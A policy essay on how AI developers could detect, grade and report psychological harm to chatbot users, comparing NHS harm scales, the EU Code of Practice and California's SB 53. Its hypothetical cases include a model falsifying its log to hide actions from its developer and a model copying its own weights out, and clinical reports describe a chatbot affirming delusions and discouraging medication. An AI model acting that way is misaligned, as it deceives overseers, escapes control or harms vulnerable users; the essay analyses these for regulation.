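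The most admired voluntary scheme is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. It removes names from the reports, which the aviation regulator can't use for enforcement, with some exceptions. The American railways copied the design, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, since they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information.

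Wei and Heim also found that few schemes both hold companies to account and help an industry learn, because people who fear a fine stop volunteering information. This is a problem for a clinical scale that triggers a duty at moderate harm, because it would use one grade for both purposes. The NHS has the same problem, since LFPSE is meant for learning but staff know that grading an incident one level higher may mean a formal apology.

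### Developers as their own graders

Under the clinical model, developers would grade harm from their own products. Hospitals also grade harm from their own care, but a nurse has usually met the patient and answers to a professional regulator as well as an employer. Someone on a company's trust and safety team may never have met the person harmed and may have no professional licence to lose. The company would also know that grading an incident as moderate could lead to a report to the regulator, a difficult phone call and perhaps a lawsuit.

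One remedy is to take the decision away from the company. Scotland already requires the opinion of a health professional who wasn't involved in the incident, and a regulator could go further by assigning clinicians whom the company doesn't choose or pay directly. That would remove most of the motive to downgrade, but clinicians could still honestly disagree, as the Korean nurses did when they had nothing to gain from their answers. Two independent clinicians, with a third to settle disputes, would be fairer for borderline cases. The regulator could save money by using one clinician for obvious cases.

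A bigger limitation is that independent graders see only what the company sends them. If staff at an AI company overlooked harm as often as staff in American hospitals do, half of it would never reach a clinician.

Audits deal with that problem better. An auditor would draw a random sample of complaints and incident records that the company had graded "none" or not graded at all, then have clinicians grade them without knowing the company's answer. Hope and colleagues used a similar method on NHS reports. At the error rate they found, a sample of 400 records graded "none" would contain about 13 cases of moderate harm or worse. But if the true rate were one in 1,000, the auditor would have about a 67% chance of finding no such cases. The auditor should therefore sample more heavily from complaints and from conversations that the company's own systems have flagged, and ask some of the users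 what happened to them.

A company could still defeat the audit by keeping poor records. Wei and Heim warn that firms afraid of lawsuits sometimes deliberately keep fewer records. A regulator would need to set minimum standards for records and treat a missing file as a breach. It would also have to protect users' privacy, because auditors would be reading intimate conversations. Penalties would need to be large enough to deter, since a fine of £1,250 for each failure would cost a developer less than paying for the clinician's time.

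### A trial that would settle the matter

None of these studies tested whether people grade harm differently when they know that a duty depends on the grade, but a randomised trial could. Researchers would collect several hundred real complaints about chatbots, with the users' consent, and interview each user after 28 days and again after six months. They would then know roughly how bad the harm turned out to be, which they could not learn from written scenarios.

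The graders would include developers' employees and independent clinicians, all grading the cases from the information available in the first week. A randomly chosen half would believe that the grades were for statistics. The other half would believe that any grade of moderate or above obliged the company to contact the user and file a report. If the second group gave lower grades to the same cases, the difference would measure how much the duty distorts grading. If each grader graded one borderline case, the trial would need just under 400 graders in each half to detect a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of those cases graded moderate.

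The trial could also test the wording by giving some graders the NHS psychological scale and others a version without its overlaps. *Reliability of a rating scale to measure severity of adverse healthcare events* is a useful model for the clinicians' part. In that study, nine clinicians from three professions, with three levels of experience, all rated the same 400 cases after training, so the researchers could separate the effects of profession, experience and type of incident.

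The researchers should publish the standard for success before they start. A reasonable standard would be a kappa of at least 0.6 at the moderate boundary, few cases of lasting harm graded below it, and little difference between the two halves. If the graders met that standard, developers could grade their own incidents, subject to audit. If only the independent clinicians met it, they should decide the grades. If nobody met it, "moderate psychological harm" would be too uncertain a trigger for penalties, and legislators would need a simpler test, such as whether the user was still unwell after 28 days.

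Employees in a trial may grade harm more honestly than employees whose bonus depends on a product launch. The regulator should therefore keep checking the grades for signs of avoidance after a duty comes into force. One sign would be a suspiciously large number of cases in which the company expected the user to recover in 26 or 27 days.

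## Whether developers can detect prolonged psychological harm and trace it to a model

To grade the harm to the frightened chatbot user, graders would have to know how long the distress lasted, how much it disrupted the user's normal life, what treatment the user had or needed, and whether a doctor made a diagnosis. An AI company rarely has any of this information at the start. It has the conversations, a record of when the account was active, and whatever users, relatives or lawyers send in.

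| What the grader needs | Conversations | Account activity | Complaints and legal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Show distress only on days when the user writes about it | Silence could mean recovery, illness or a switch to another product | Can cover the whole period, but may arrive months later |
| Effect on daily life | The user may mention missed work or lost sleep | Use at 4 a.m. every night suggests lost sleep, but little else | Often describe it in detail, from one side |
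| Treatment | The user may mention it | Nothing | May include medical records |
| Diagnosis | The user may report one, hide one or not have been assessed | Nothing | May include medical records |

Developers can also miss harm they aren't looking for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that some users caught up in strange conversations with ChatGPT recovered within hours, while others felt the effects for weeks or months. OpenAI didn't see the scale of the problem at the time because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material.

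*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. OpenAI can therefore follow a user's state across conversations, which is necessary for measuring how long harm lasts. But it keeps the notes only for a limited time, and the system covers only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. It would miss a month of fear in which the user never mentioned any of these.

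### OpenAI's prevalence figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave separate estimates for three kinds of warning sign. The last column applies them to 800 million weekly users, roughly ChatGPT's total at the time.

| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
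| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Adding these rows together would count some users more than once, because some show more than one kind of sign. The categories are also easy to mix up. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the paper on the eight escalation criteria, describes the 0.07% as including suicidal thoughts, which OpenAI counts separately.

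OpenAI doesn't appear to have published newer figures. In September, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still used the earlier ones to estimate that more than a million users a week discuss suicide and self-harm. Those estimates were almost a year old by then, and OpenAI had warned from the start that they might change materially as its methods and users changed.

The figures are weekly snapshots, so they don't show how long anyone's distress lasts. If the same 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania four weeks in a row, many of them might have reached the 28-day threshold. Perhaps nobody would have reached it if the signs appeared in different people each week, 2.24 million in total. OpenAI could find out which case is closer to the truth by counting how many users flagged in one week are flagged again four weeks later, although the count would miss anyone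 who had stopped using ChatGPT.

False alarms also make detection difficult. OpenAI accepts some so that it can catch more real cases, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. To illustrate with invented error rates, suppose 7,000 of 10 million users are psychotic or manic, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 6,300 people correctly and 9,993 wrongly, so about six in ten of the people it flagged would be well. OpenAI gives no error rate for its own detectors, so a regulator can't tell how many of the 560,000 were ill.

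Classifiers also underestimate how severe some content is. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says this is usually why the company's safeguards fail to block harmful content.

OpenAI's measurements of its own model are more reliable. Clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses to serious mental health situations and found that the new GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses than GPT-4o, depending on the category. But the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. Two people answering a yes-or-no question at random would agree about half the time, so the kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.54 at best. The clinicians were also grading text they could read in full, which is easier than judging how a stranger has fared over a month.

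### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They studied "disempowerment", which they define as a person coming to hold false beliefs about reality, making value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or acting against their own values. They did not study mental illness.

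A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe", and software grouped descriptions of the conversations into anonymous summaries. The ratings mostly measure a conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs or actions. The researchers counted the distortion as actual only if the conversation contained evidence of it, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude wrote.

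| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Evidence that the user's view of reality was actually distorted | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Evidence that the user's actions were actually distorted | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |

"Severe" means something very different in this study than in LFPSE. A conversation can be rated severe because Claude confirmed a delusion, even if the user did not take it seriously. A user in severe crisis may have been in crisis before opening the app, and Claude may have helped.

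The study looked at conversations one at a time and did not follow users up. Sharma and colleagues regard the figures for actual distortion as a lower bound, because people who regret taking Claude's advice may not come back to say so. The ratings are also too imprecise for a legal threshold. More than 95% of them fell within one level of a human's rating, but mild and moderate are neighbouring levels, and the difference between them would matter a great deal to a regulator.

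In the study, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and to those in which they had apparently adopted false beliefs. Users who regretted acting on Claude's advice gave much lower ratings. A company that relied on complaints would therefore hear from people who knew something had gone wrong, and might mistake the satisfaction of users with distorted beliefs for good service.

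Sharma and colleagues also examined how these patterns changed over time. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, so the researchers used more than 500,000 that users had rated. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers don't attribute the rise to those models, because it took several months, when a faulty release would be expected to cause a sudden jump, and because the people who chose to give ratings may have changed. If Anthropic can't tie a trend across half a million conversations to a model, it will often struggle to trace one user's harm to a model.

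### Why a warning sign is not proof

With 800 million people using a product each week, some will be psychotic, manic or suicidal whatever the product does. Unwell people may also be more likely to use it. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) cites an October 2025 survey in which over a third of British adults had used a chatbot to support their mental health. If people turn to chatbots because they feel bad, heavy users will be in worse health than light users even if the chatbot does them no harm.

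Developers can just as easily miss real harm. A user who never writes anything alarming may still be losing sleep and withdrawing from friends. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or suicidal crisis over days or weeks, rarely with a single turning point, so no one message would stand out.

Developers can test whether a model worsens users' mental health by releasing an update to a randomly chosen half of them first and checking whether that half shows more warning signs than the other. This deals with most of the objections above, because both halves should contain the same proportion of people who were already ill. The test would still measure warning signs rather than harm, and a three-day test would miss a fault that takes a month to do damage.

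Even with a clear result, the company couldn't say whom it had harmed. Suppose an update raises the rate of flagged users from 20 to 28 per 100,000. Among 12.5 million users, the company would flag 3,500 instead of the expected 2,500. The update would account for about 1,000 of them, but if nothing else separates the flagged users, the chance that it made the difference for any one of them would be only 29%. The company could therefore truthfully tell each of them that it probably wasn't responsible, even if it knew that the update had hurt about 1,000 people. It could say that the update was probably to blame in a typical case only if the rate more than doubled.

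### What clinicians have reported

The most informative published case comes from a London hospital. A man in his 30s with no psychiatric history took a large dose of magic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, at a recreational event. Over the next week he slept about five hours in six nights and talked at length to ChatGPT (GPT-4o). He came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected.

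He later gave his doctors a transcript. In it, the chatbot gave some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan. But when he asked whether he had completed life, it told him he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment". It also played down the possibility that he was manic and discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the emergency department had prescribed. He refused the drug and cited a chatbot's advice as a reason.

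Doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act. He spent about two weeks in hospital and later six more weeks as a voluntary patient in a private unit, and he recovered. His harm would probably be moderate on the NHS psychological scale, because treatment and recovery took less than six months. It would be severe on the illustrative scale for AI incidents, because he needed more than two weeks of inpatient care.

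Shah and Morrin say that nobody can determine how much the chatbot contributed, if at all, and that the drugs are the more likely cause. The patient called the episode a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis".

The case also shows how little OpenAI could have learned on its own. The transcript contained many warning signs, including questions about mania and about why he was in hospital, but it ended just before his detention. His care plan banned ChatGPT, so OpenAI would have had no new chats from him during the weeks when the harm was easiest to measure. His doctors saw only the one discussion he gave them. They note that he might have asked for such a supportive tone in a separate chat, which OpenAI could have checked.

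Other reports raise different doubts about cause. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to A&E in west London after a week of confusion and total insomnia. They had found thousands of chatbot messages going back three months, some suggesting that she had supernatural powers. She also had cold symptoms and a mild fever, and doctors investigated physical causes extensively. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who was already receiving treatment for a first episode of psychosis. After six weeks his symptoms had improved little, and his parents reported that he now spent most evenings alone with an AI. In this case the illness came first. The chatbot may have slowed his recovery, or his continuing illness may have drawn him to it.

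Case reports like these can show that a harm is possible but not how often it happens. Counting them can also mislead, because not every published "case" describes a patient. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review of the field, numbers its entries as cases, but Case 21 is an expert commentary and Case 22 is a review of other studies. Theories of how the harm occurs are also at an early stage. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that a user's existing vulnerabilities interact with a chatbot's flattery and false statements, but they call this mechanism provisional.

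Studies that follow ordinary users over time would be more useful than further case reports. OpenAI worked with an MIT laboratory on a study that produced troubling findings about heavy users. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the study gave safety researchers the idea of nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Three employees said that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed, and the company shelved the idea until reports of severe cases emerged months later. A better study would record people's mental health before they begin heavy use, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the heavy use or the poor mental health came first.

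### What the lawsuits allege

Lawsuits describe some of the most serious harm, but these are still allegations. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026), a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Dunya News' *California man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT worsened his mental illness* (2026) reports a man's claim that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions and contributed to a suicide attempt. OpenAI replied that its models encourage users to seek real-world help. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) covers a claim that ChatGPT broke Californian law by advising a man on mental health treatment. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits over mental health harm and the death of a 15-year-old.

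A Californian court has grouped a number of such cases into one proceeding, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). This is an administrative step and does not decide who is right. OpenAI asks people to reserve judgement because initial filings often leave out relevant facts.

Litigation can bring together the full conversation logs and the medical records, which clinicians and developers can't easily do by themselves. But it is a slow way to learn about a fault, and few people would sue over fear that lasted five weeks.

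### Which test of cause to use

The *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* says an AI incident caused a harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred, or probably would not have, without the incident. The cause can be indirect. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system misreads a scan, a doctor relies on the misreading, and the patient suffers from the wrong treatment. The draft excludes harm from a user's wrong and unexpected use, but covers harm from misuse the provider could reasonably foresee.

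NHS England grades an incident as fatal if it may have contributed to the death, which is a much easier test to meet. The table applies four tests to the London patient, treating the chatbot's answers as the incident. Two of the tests cover only deaths, so the table applies them as if he had died during the episode.

| Test | What it requires | The London patient |
|---|---|---|
| EU draft guidance | The harm in its concrete form would probably not have occurred without the incident | Arguable |
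| NHS fatal grade | The incident may have contributed | Met |
| Regulation 20, for a death | The death relates directly to the incident | Probably not met |
| Welsh duty of candour | The care was or may have been a factor | Met |

The EU test is arguable because it depends heavily on the words "in its concrete form". OpenAI could say that the drugs would have made the patient manic anyway. His lawyer could answer that without ChatGPT he would have had different delusions and perhaps been given olanzapine earlier, so the illness he actually had would not have occurred. Gomez and colleagues found that the question of whether harm would have happened without the AI cannot be answered for a single interaction, because the harm builds up over many.

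"May have contributed" is a better test for a duty to report or explain, because a company can apply it before anyone has settled the cause. On its own, though, it would cover almost any psychotic patient who talks to a chatbot. A regulator could narrow it by also requiring evidence that the model did something wrong, such as affirming a delusion or discouraging prescribed medicine. Developers are well placed to check this. OpenAI already uses AI judges to diagnose faults across millions of conversations, including some faults that users apparently couldn't have noticed. In the London case, the transcript would be enough evidence. The company would have to give the man an account of what its model told him, but it wouldn't have to accept that the model made him ill.

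Investigators can check the model's conduct later only if the developer keeps the evidence. Under the draft guidance, providers of high-risk systems must tell the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect the investigation, which may include changing log files. A chatbot developer that replaces its models every few months would need to keep the old version available so that investigators could send it the same messages again. The London patient ran a similar test when he gave the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor or another health professional. Such a test can show that a safer answer was possible, but not that he would have listened to it.

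### Whether "likely to" removes the 28-day wait

Regulation 20 also covers distress that is likely to last 28 days, so nobody legally has to wait until the 28th day. This helps an AI company only if someone can predict whether distress will last that long.

It is sometimes easy to predict whether psychological harm will last a month. A psychiatrist who had just detained the London patient, after a week of worsening mania, could reasonably have expected him to be unwell for that long. The prediction is harder for a frightened chatbot user who complains on the third day, because some people recover from such episodes in hours and others take months. No developer has published how many of its distressed users are still distressed four weeks later.

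With that information, the prediction would improve quickly as time passed. In the invented figures below, "likely" means more likely than not.

| Days since the distress began | Users still distressed, out of 100 | Chance of reaching 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 15% |
| 7 | 40 | 38% |
| 14 | 25 | 60% |
| 28 | 15 | Reached |

On these figures, the duty would begin during the second week for a typical user, and sooner for someone already too ill to work. The words "likely to" would therefore shorten the wait by about half, but only if somebody spoke to the user after the first complaint. A sensible rule would have the company offer a call within days and another after a fortnight, as well as the one at 28 days.

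A duty that depends on what companies know gives them a reason not to ask users about harm. A regulator could remove that incentive by treating a complaint the company doesn't follow up as evidence against the company. For example, if a user reported severe distress and the company never followed up, the regulator could presume that the distress had lasted 28 days unless the company showed otherwise.

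### The privacy cost of following users up

Following up people who complain is fairly uncontroversial, because they made contact first. Following up everyone a detector flags would be harder and more controversial. If OpenAI rang all 560,000 users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week, and each call took 20 minutes, it would need nearly 5,000 full-time staff. Many of those users would be well and might be appalled to learn why the company was calling.

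The call could harm some of those who were ill. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude had confirmed users' beliefs that family members, colleagues or intelligence agencies were watching them. A stranger who rang someone with such a belief to say that a company had noticed something in their private messages would give them real evidence that they were being watched.

People already read more of these conversations than users may realise. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports from leaked documents that humans read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contain sensitive personal information. Reading more conversations wouldn't necessarily enable a developer to act in time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing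 messages it had to search through. If users come to expect such readers, some will stop confiding in the chatbot. The company would then lose its warning signs, and a lonely person might have nobody to tell.

Anthropic's method protects users' privacy much better, but a company can't work out whom to contact from summaries that identify nobody. No design can fully avoid this conflict, because a company must know who was harmed to fulfil the duty of candour, and privacy is easiest to protect when users aren't identified.

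A company could invite a small random sample of users, some flagged and some not, to answer a few questions about sleep, work and mood, and ask them again 28 days later. If 1,000 flagged users took part and 20% were still unwell, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points. The sickest people might be the least likely to reply, so the survey would probably underestimate how many remain unwell. It would still give clinicians the recovery figures they need to make predictions, and answers from unflagged users would show how much distress the detectors miss.

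Users can also choose in advance who should hear about a crisis. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes an optional feature that lets a user name another adult. If automated systems detect a serious risk of self-harm, trained staff review the conversation and may send that person a deliberately brief alert. A company could extend this by asking the contact a month later, with the user's permission, how the user is doing. The main weakness is that people have to set up the feature while they are well, because someone in crisis may find that hard, as NPR reports.

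### Reports from clinicians, coroners and families

People outside the company already know most of what a grader needs. A psychiatrist knows the diagnosis, the treatment and roughly how long the illness lasted. In all three clinical cases, relatives also supplied important evidence. The London patient's partner described his long, intense conversations with ChatGPT, the girl's parents found her messages, and the 19-year-old's parents noticed his growing secrecy.

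This favours the scheme that Au Yeung and colleagues suggest, in which clinicians report mental health harm from AI much as they report side effects from medicines. Healthy users would face no extra monitoring, and the clinicians would have no product to defend. Coroners, who can obtain medical records and question witnesses, could report deaths in the same way, but they would learn of a case only after the person had died.

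Outside reports are also biased. Clinicians see people who seek help or whose families insist on it, so their reports would over-represent severe illness. Clinicians can also miss a chatbot's role if they don't think to ask about it. Families may blame the chatbot because it is the most visible change in a relative's life, even when drugs, debt or bereavement contributed more. The London patient had experienced all three.

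A clinician usually won't know which version of a model the patient was using or what else was in the conversation, so the report would need to identify that conversation. With the patient's consent, the clinician could attach a code generated in the app, which the company could use to retrieve the logs and the model version. An independent clinician could then read the report alongside the logs and grade the harm. If the patient refused, the report would still count in the statistics, but the company couldn't investigate the conversation.

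None of this would reach a frightened user who saw no doctor, told no relative and never complained. The only likely way to find that person is for the app to occasionally offer every user an optional check-in that asks how they have been sleeping.

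## What each threshold would catch, and how many reports it would bring

We can compare the three views using the six invented cases below. In each, the developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and the model is a frontier model on sale in both the EU and California.

- Ten days of distress: a user is frightened for ten days after long chatbot conversations, misses two days of work and sees no doctor.
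- Three-week admission: a chatbot affirms a user's delusions. The user spends three weeks in a psychiatric hospital and recovers within four months.
- Suicide: a user dies by suicide after months of conversations in which the chatbot never suggested getting help.
- Fake images: users in several countries make 5,000 sexualised images of real people, and other people see them.
- Stolen weights: an outsider copies the weights of a highly capable model. Nobody is known to have been hurt.
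- Deception in testing: during a test of coding ability, a model falsifies its log to hide its actions from the developer. No harm follows.

The table applies the illustrative clinical scale (adapted from the NHS), the EU Code, California's SB 53, and the eight criteria of Gomez and colleagues. Under those eight criteria, "discard" rules out only an international response.

| Case | Adapted clinical scale | EU Code | SB 53 | Gomez and colleagues |
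|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days of distress | Low; no report or notice | No report | No report | Discard |
| Three-week admission | Severe; report, and notice to the user | Report within 15 days | No report | Discard, unless grouped with similar cases |
| Suicide | Fatal; report, and notice to the family | Report within 10 days | Probably no report | Escalate or discard, depending on the version |
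| Fake images | Moderate or severe for each person shown; report, and notice to those the company can identify | Probably a report within 15 days | No report | Escalate |
| Stolen weights | No grade; no report | Report within 5 days, though a developer could dispute it | No report | Escalate at once |
| Deception in testing | No grade; no report | Probably no report | Report within 15 days if the risk of catastrophe is materially higher | Alert at most, if the developer is still in control |

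SB 53 requires a report in at most one case, in which nobody was hurt. The clinical scale covers the three cases in which people were badly harmed, but not the two in which nobody was. The EU Code has the widest reach and would probably require four reports, but it doesn't require the developer to contact anyone who was harmed.

### Where the answers are open to dispute

The user with ten days of distress is just below moderate harm on the clinical scale. If the same user had missed a week of work, the grade would be moderate and the company would have to report the incident and give an explanation. Under every other rule in the table, the missed week would make no difference.

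The three-week admission is severe only because the adapted scale counts inpatient care. It would be moderate on the NHS psychological scale. Under the EU Code, the developer could question whether the harm was "serious", and Gomez and colleagues object that developers have no measurable threshold for that word. But a hospital stay is about the clearest evidence of serious harm a developer could have.

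Whether the suicide is reported depends largely on whether the developer finds out about it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) starts the ten days when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. It also tells developers to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. If the family kept the death private, the ten days might never start. SB 53 would apply only if the chatbot's behaviour counted as a loss of control.

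The two papers on the eight criteria treat a single death differently. In the longer paper, harm at level 4 or 5 is enough for escalation. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, by Gomez and colleagues, also requires the harm to spread across borders, so one suicide in one country would probably not be escalated.

The fake images could count as one incident or 5,000. The clinical scale grades the harm to each person shown, but the company could put all the grades in one report. The EU Code lets a developer add similar serious incidents to its report on the first one if they occur within the reporting period. A developer might still argue that the images don't breach any EU obligation that protects fundamental rights. The Commission's draft guidance on when such a breach is reportable wouldn't settle the argument because the guidance doesn't address the reporting duty for general-purpose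 models, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains.

The draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) also quotes the EU AI Act's definition of a "widespread infringement", which includes unlawful acts that harm the collective interests of individuals. Providers of high-risk systems have two days to report one. The EU Code has no such category, so developers of general-purpose models would have 15 days, during which users could make many more images.

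The EU Code lists the theft of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach and gives developers five days to report it. But the Act's definition of a serious incident requires one of the listed harms, and Gomez and colleagues read it as requiring harm that has already occurred. A developer could therefore argue that a theft with no known victim isn't a serious incident, so the deadline never started. A regulator would probably reject this argument because it would make the Code's mention of stolen weights nearly pointless.

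SB 53 is clearer, because stolen weights count only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises, which can include the loss of more than $1 billion in property, but the model itself must have done something on the law's list, such as evading its developer's control. A theft by people therefore wouldn't qualify, even though property can be intangible, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and a frontier model's weights might be worth that much. A fall in the company's share price wouldn't count as lost property, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

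If the model copied its own weights to an outside server, the developer would have a weaker case for staying silent, but could still argue that it had lost nothing because it kept the original.

In the deception case, the developer was testing coding, so SB 53's exemption for tests meant to elicit deception doesn't apply. The developer would have to decide whether a falsified log shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and has an interest in deciding that the log doesn't. Under the EU Code, the episode would at most be a near miss, and developers need to provide data on a near miss only when it may be connected to a serious incident.

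A company that doesn't have to report an incident can still be sued over it. In August, California said the Hugging Face hack fell below SB 53's threshold. Three months later, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over the same incident, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026).

### How many reports moderate harm would bring

The number of reports depends mostly on how many people suffer moderate harm, which nobody knows. A rough estimate needs three figures:

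weekly reports = weekly users × share with warning signs × share of those who newly reach moderate harm

OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people a week. If we assume that 1% of them newly reach moderate harm each week after the chatbot did something wrong, such as affirming a delusion, there would be 5,600 reports a week.

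The 1% is a guess, because no developer has published data that would supply the figure. "Newly" matters because many of the same people may show signs every week, and the company should report each case only once. The table varies both percentages tenfold in each direction.

| Share of users with warning signs | 0.1% newly reach moderate harm | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.007% | 56 | 560 | 5,600 |
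| 0.07% | 560 | **5,600** | 56,000 |
| 0.7% | 5,600 | 56,000 | 560,000 |

The highest figure is 10,000 times the lowest, and the higher figures are harder to believe. At 560,000 a week, about one user in 27 would suffer moderate harm each year, and doctors would surely have noticed. At 5,600, it would be about one in 2,700, which could easily escape attention. The number of users is the most certain of the three inputs, and a company with 80 million users could divide every result by ten.

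All these figures assume that the company learns of every case. If it learned of only one harmed user in 20, 5,600 reports would become 280. A low number of reports could therefore mean that the product is safe or that the company isn't looking for harm. The estimate also leaves out fear, debt, dependence, fake images, and distress without signs of psychosis or mania.

### Comparison with the NHS

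The NHS in England is an example of a very large reporting system. The totals come from NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026), and the weekly averages are rounded.

| Physical harm | Incidents, January to March 2026 | Average per week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 473,479 | 36,800 |
| Low | 223,409 | 17,400 |
| Moderate | 35,221 | 2,740 |
| Severe | 3,611 | 280 |
| Fatal | 4,126 | 320 |
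| All graded incidents | 739,846 | 57,500 |

About 3,340 incidents a week across the whole NHS in England were moderate or worse. The central estimate for one chatbot is about 1.7 times that number. The highest estimate is about nine times the total number of incidents that LFPSE receives. The comparison is loose, because the NHS figures leave out psychological grades and the chatbot's users live all over the world.

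The 205 trusts recorded nearly 94% of the incidents. If the same share applies to the more serious incidents, each trust averages roughly 15 a week at moderate harm or above. A single AI company would have to handle thousands a week.

In the NHS figures, counting moderate harm as well as severe and fatal harm multiplies the number of incidents by about 5.6. In 2013, the CQC expected a larger, ninefold increase.

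### What a regulator could read

A national regulator would mainly need reports about people in its own country. If we also assume that 4% of the chatbot's users live in the UK, a British regulator would receive 224 reports a week at the central estimate. If each report took an hour to read and each official had 30 hours a week for reading, seven or eight officials could keep up. At the highest estimate, the regulator would need nearly 750 officials.

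A regulator that only had to read short reports could handle the central estimate, but investigating them would take much more work. Under the EU Code, an incident that takes four months to resolve would require an initial report, at least three updates and a final report. If every moderate case took that long and followed the same procedure, 5,600 cases a week would eventually produce about 28,000 documents a week.

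The NHS manages volume by using its physical harm grades to prioritise the most severe cases for clinical review, according to NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report* (2026). California has less freedom to do this because, in AGORA's text of SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services "shall" review reports from developers but "may" review those from the public. If legislators added moderate harm to the law without changing that wording, officials would have to review every such case that developers reported. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues include the method for triaging incident information among the early design choices that will affect how California manages risk for years.

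### Designs for frontier developers

A regulator could set different thresholds for different duties. The table sets out four duties that could work separately or together. The report volumes use the central estimate and assume that the company finds every case.

| Duty | Likely volume | Main cost | Who would accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reports of severe harm and death | About 1,000 a week worldwide, 40 of them from the UK | Investigating each case and arguing about cause | Supporters of clinical grading; supporters of narrow reporting, if they count severe psychiatric illness |
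| Quarterly totals for moderate harm | Four a year from each company | Agreeing categories and auditing the figures | Supporters of population triggers; supporters of clinical grading, if users also get notice |
| Immediate reports of listed dangers | Probably few | Defining the dangers | Supporters of danger triggers and many supporters of narrow reporting |
| Notice to the person harmed, from moderate harm upwards | 5,600 a week worldwide; none to the regulator | Company staff, legal exposure and some harmful or mistaken calls | Supporters of clinical grading; others might, because it adds nothing to the regulator's workload |

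The figure of 1,000 assumes that chatbot harm divides between the grades as physical harm does in the NHS, where 18% of incidents at moderate or above are severe or fatal. If each of 40 cases a week took an official a full working day, the British regulator would need nine or ten people. The number of reports could be much lower, because a developer could combine cases with the same cause, as the EU Code allows. The regulator should then require a count of the people harmed, since one report might cover a single hospital admission or 20.

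There is a precedent for this threshold at NHS England, which treats recording as voluntary except for deaths and severe harm that providers must report by law. California and New York would have to extend their AI laws beyond bodily injury before the three-week admission could meet the threshold.

Quarterly totals would spare the regulator thousands of individual files and keep users' intimate conversations from the government. SB 53 already requires large developers to send California summaries, normally every quarter, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). A summary of harm to users could follow the same timetable. It should give the number of cases at each grade, the number of users and the number of cases in which the company doesn't know what happened.

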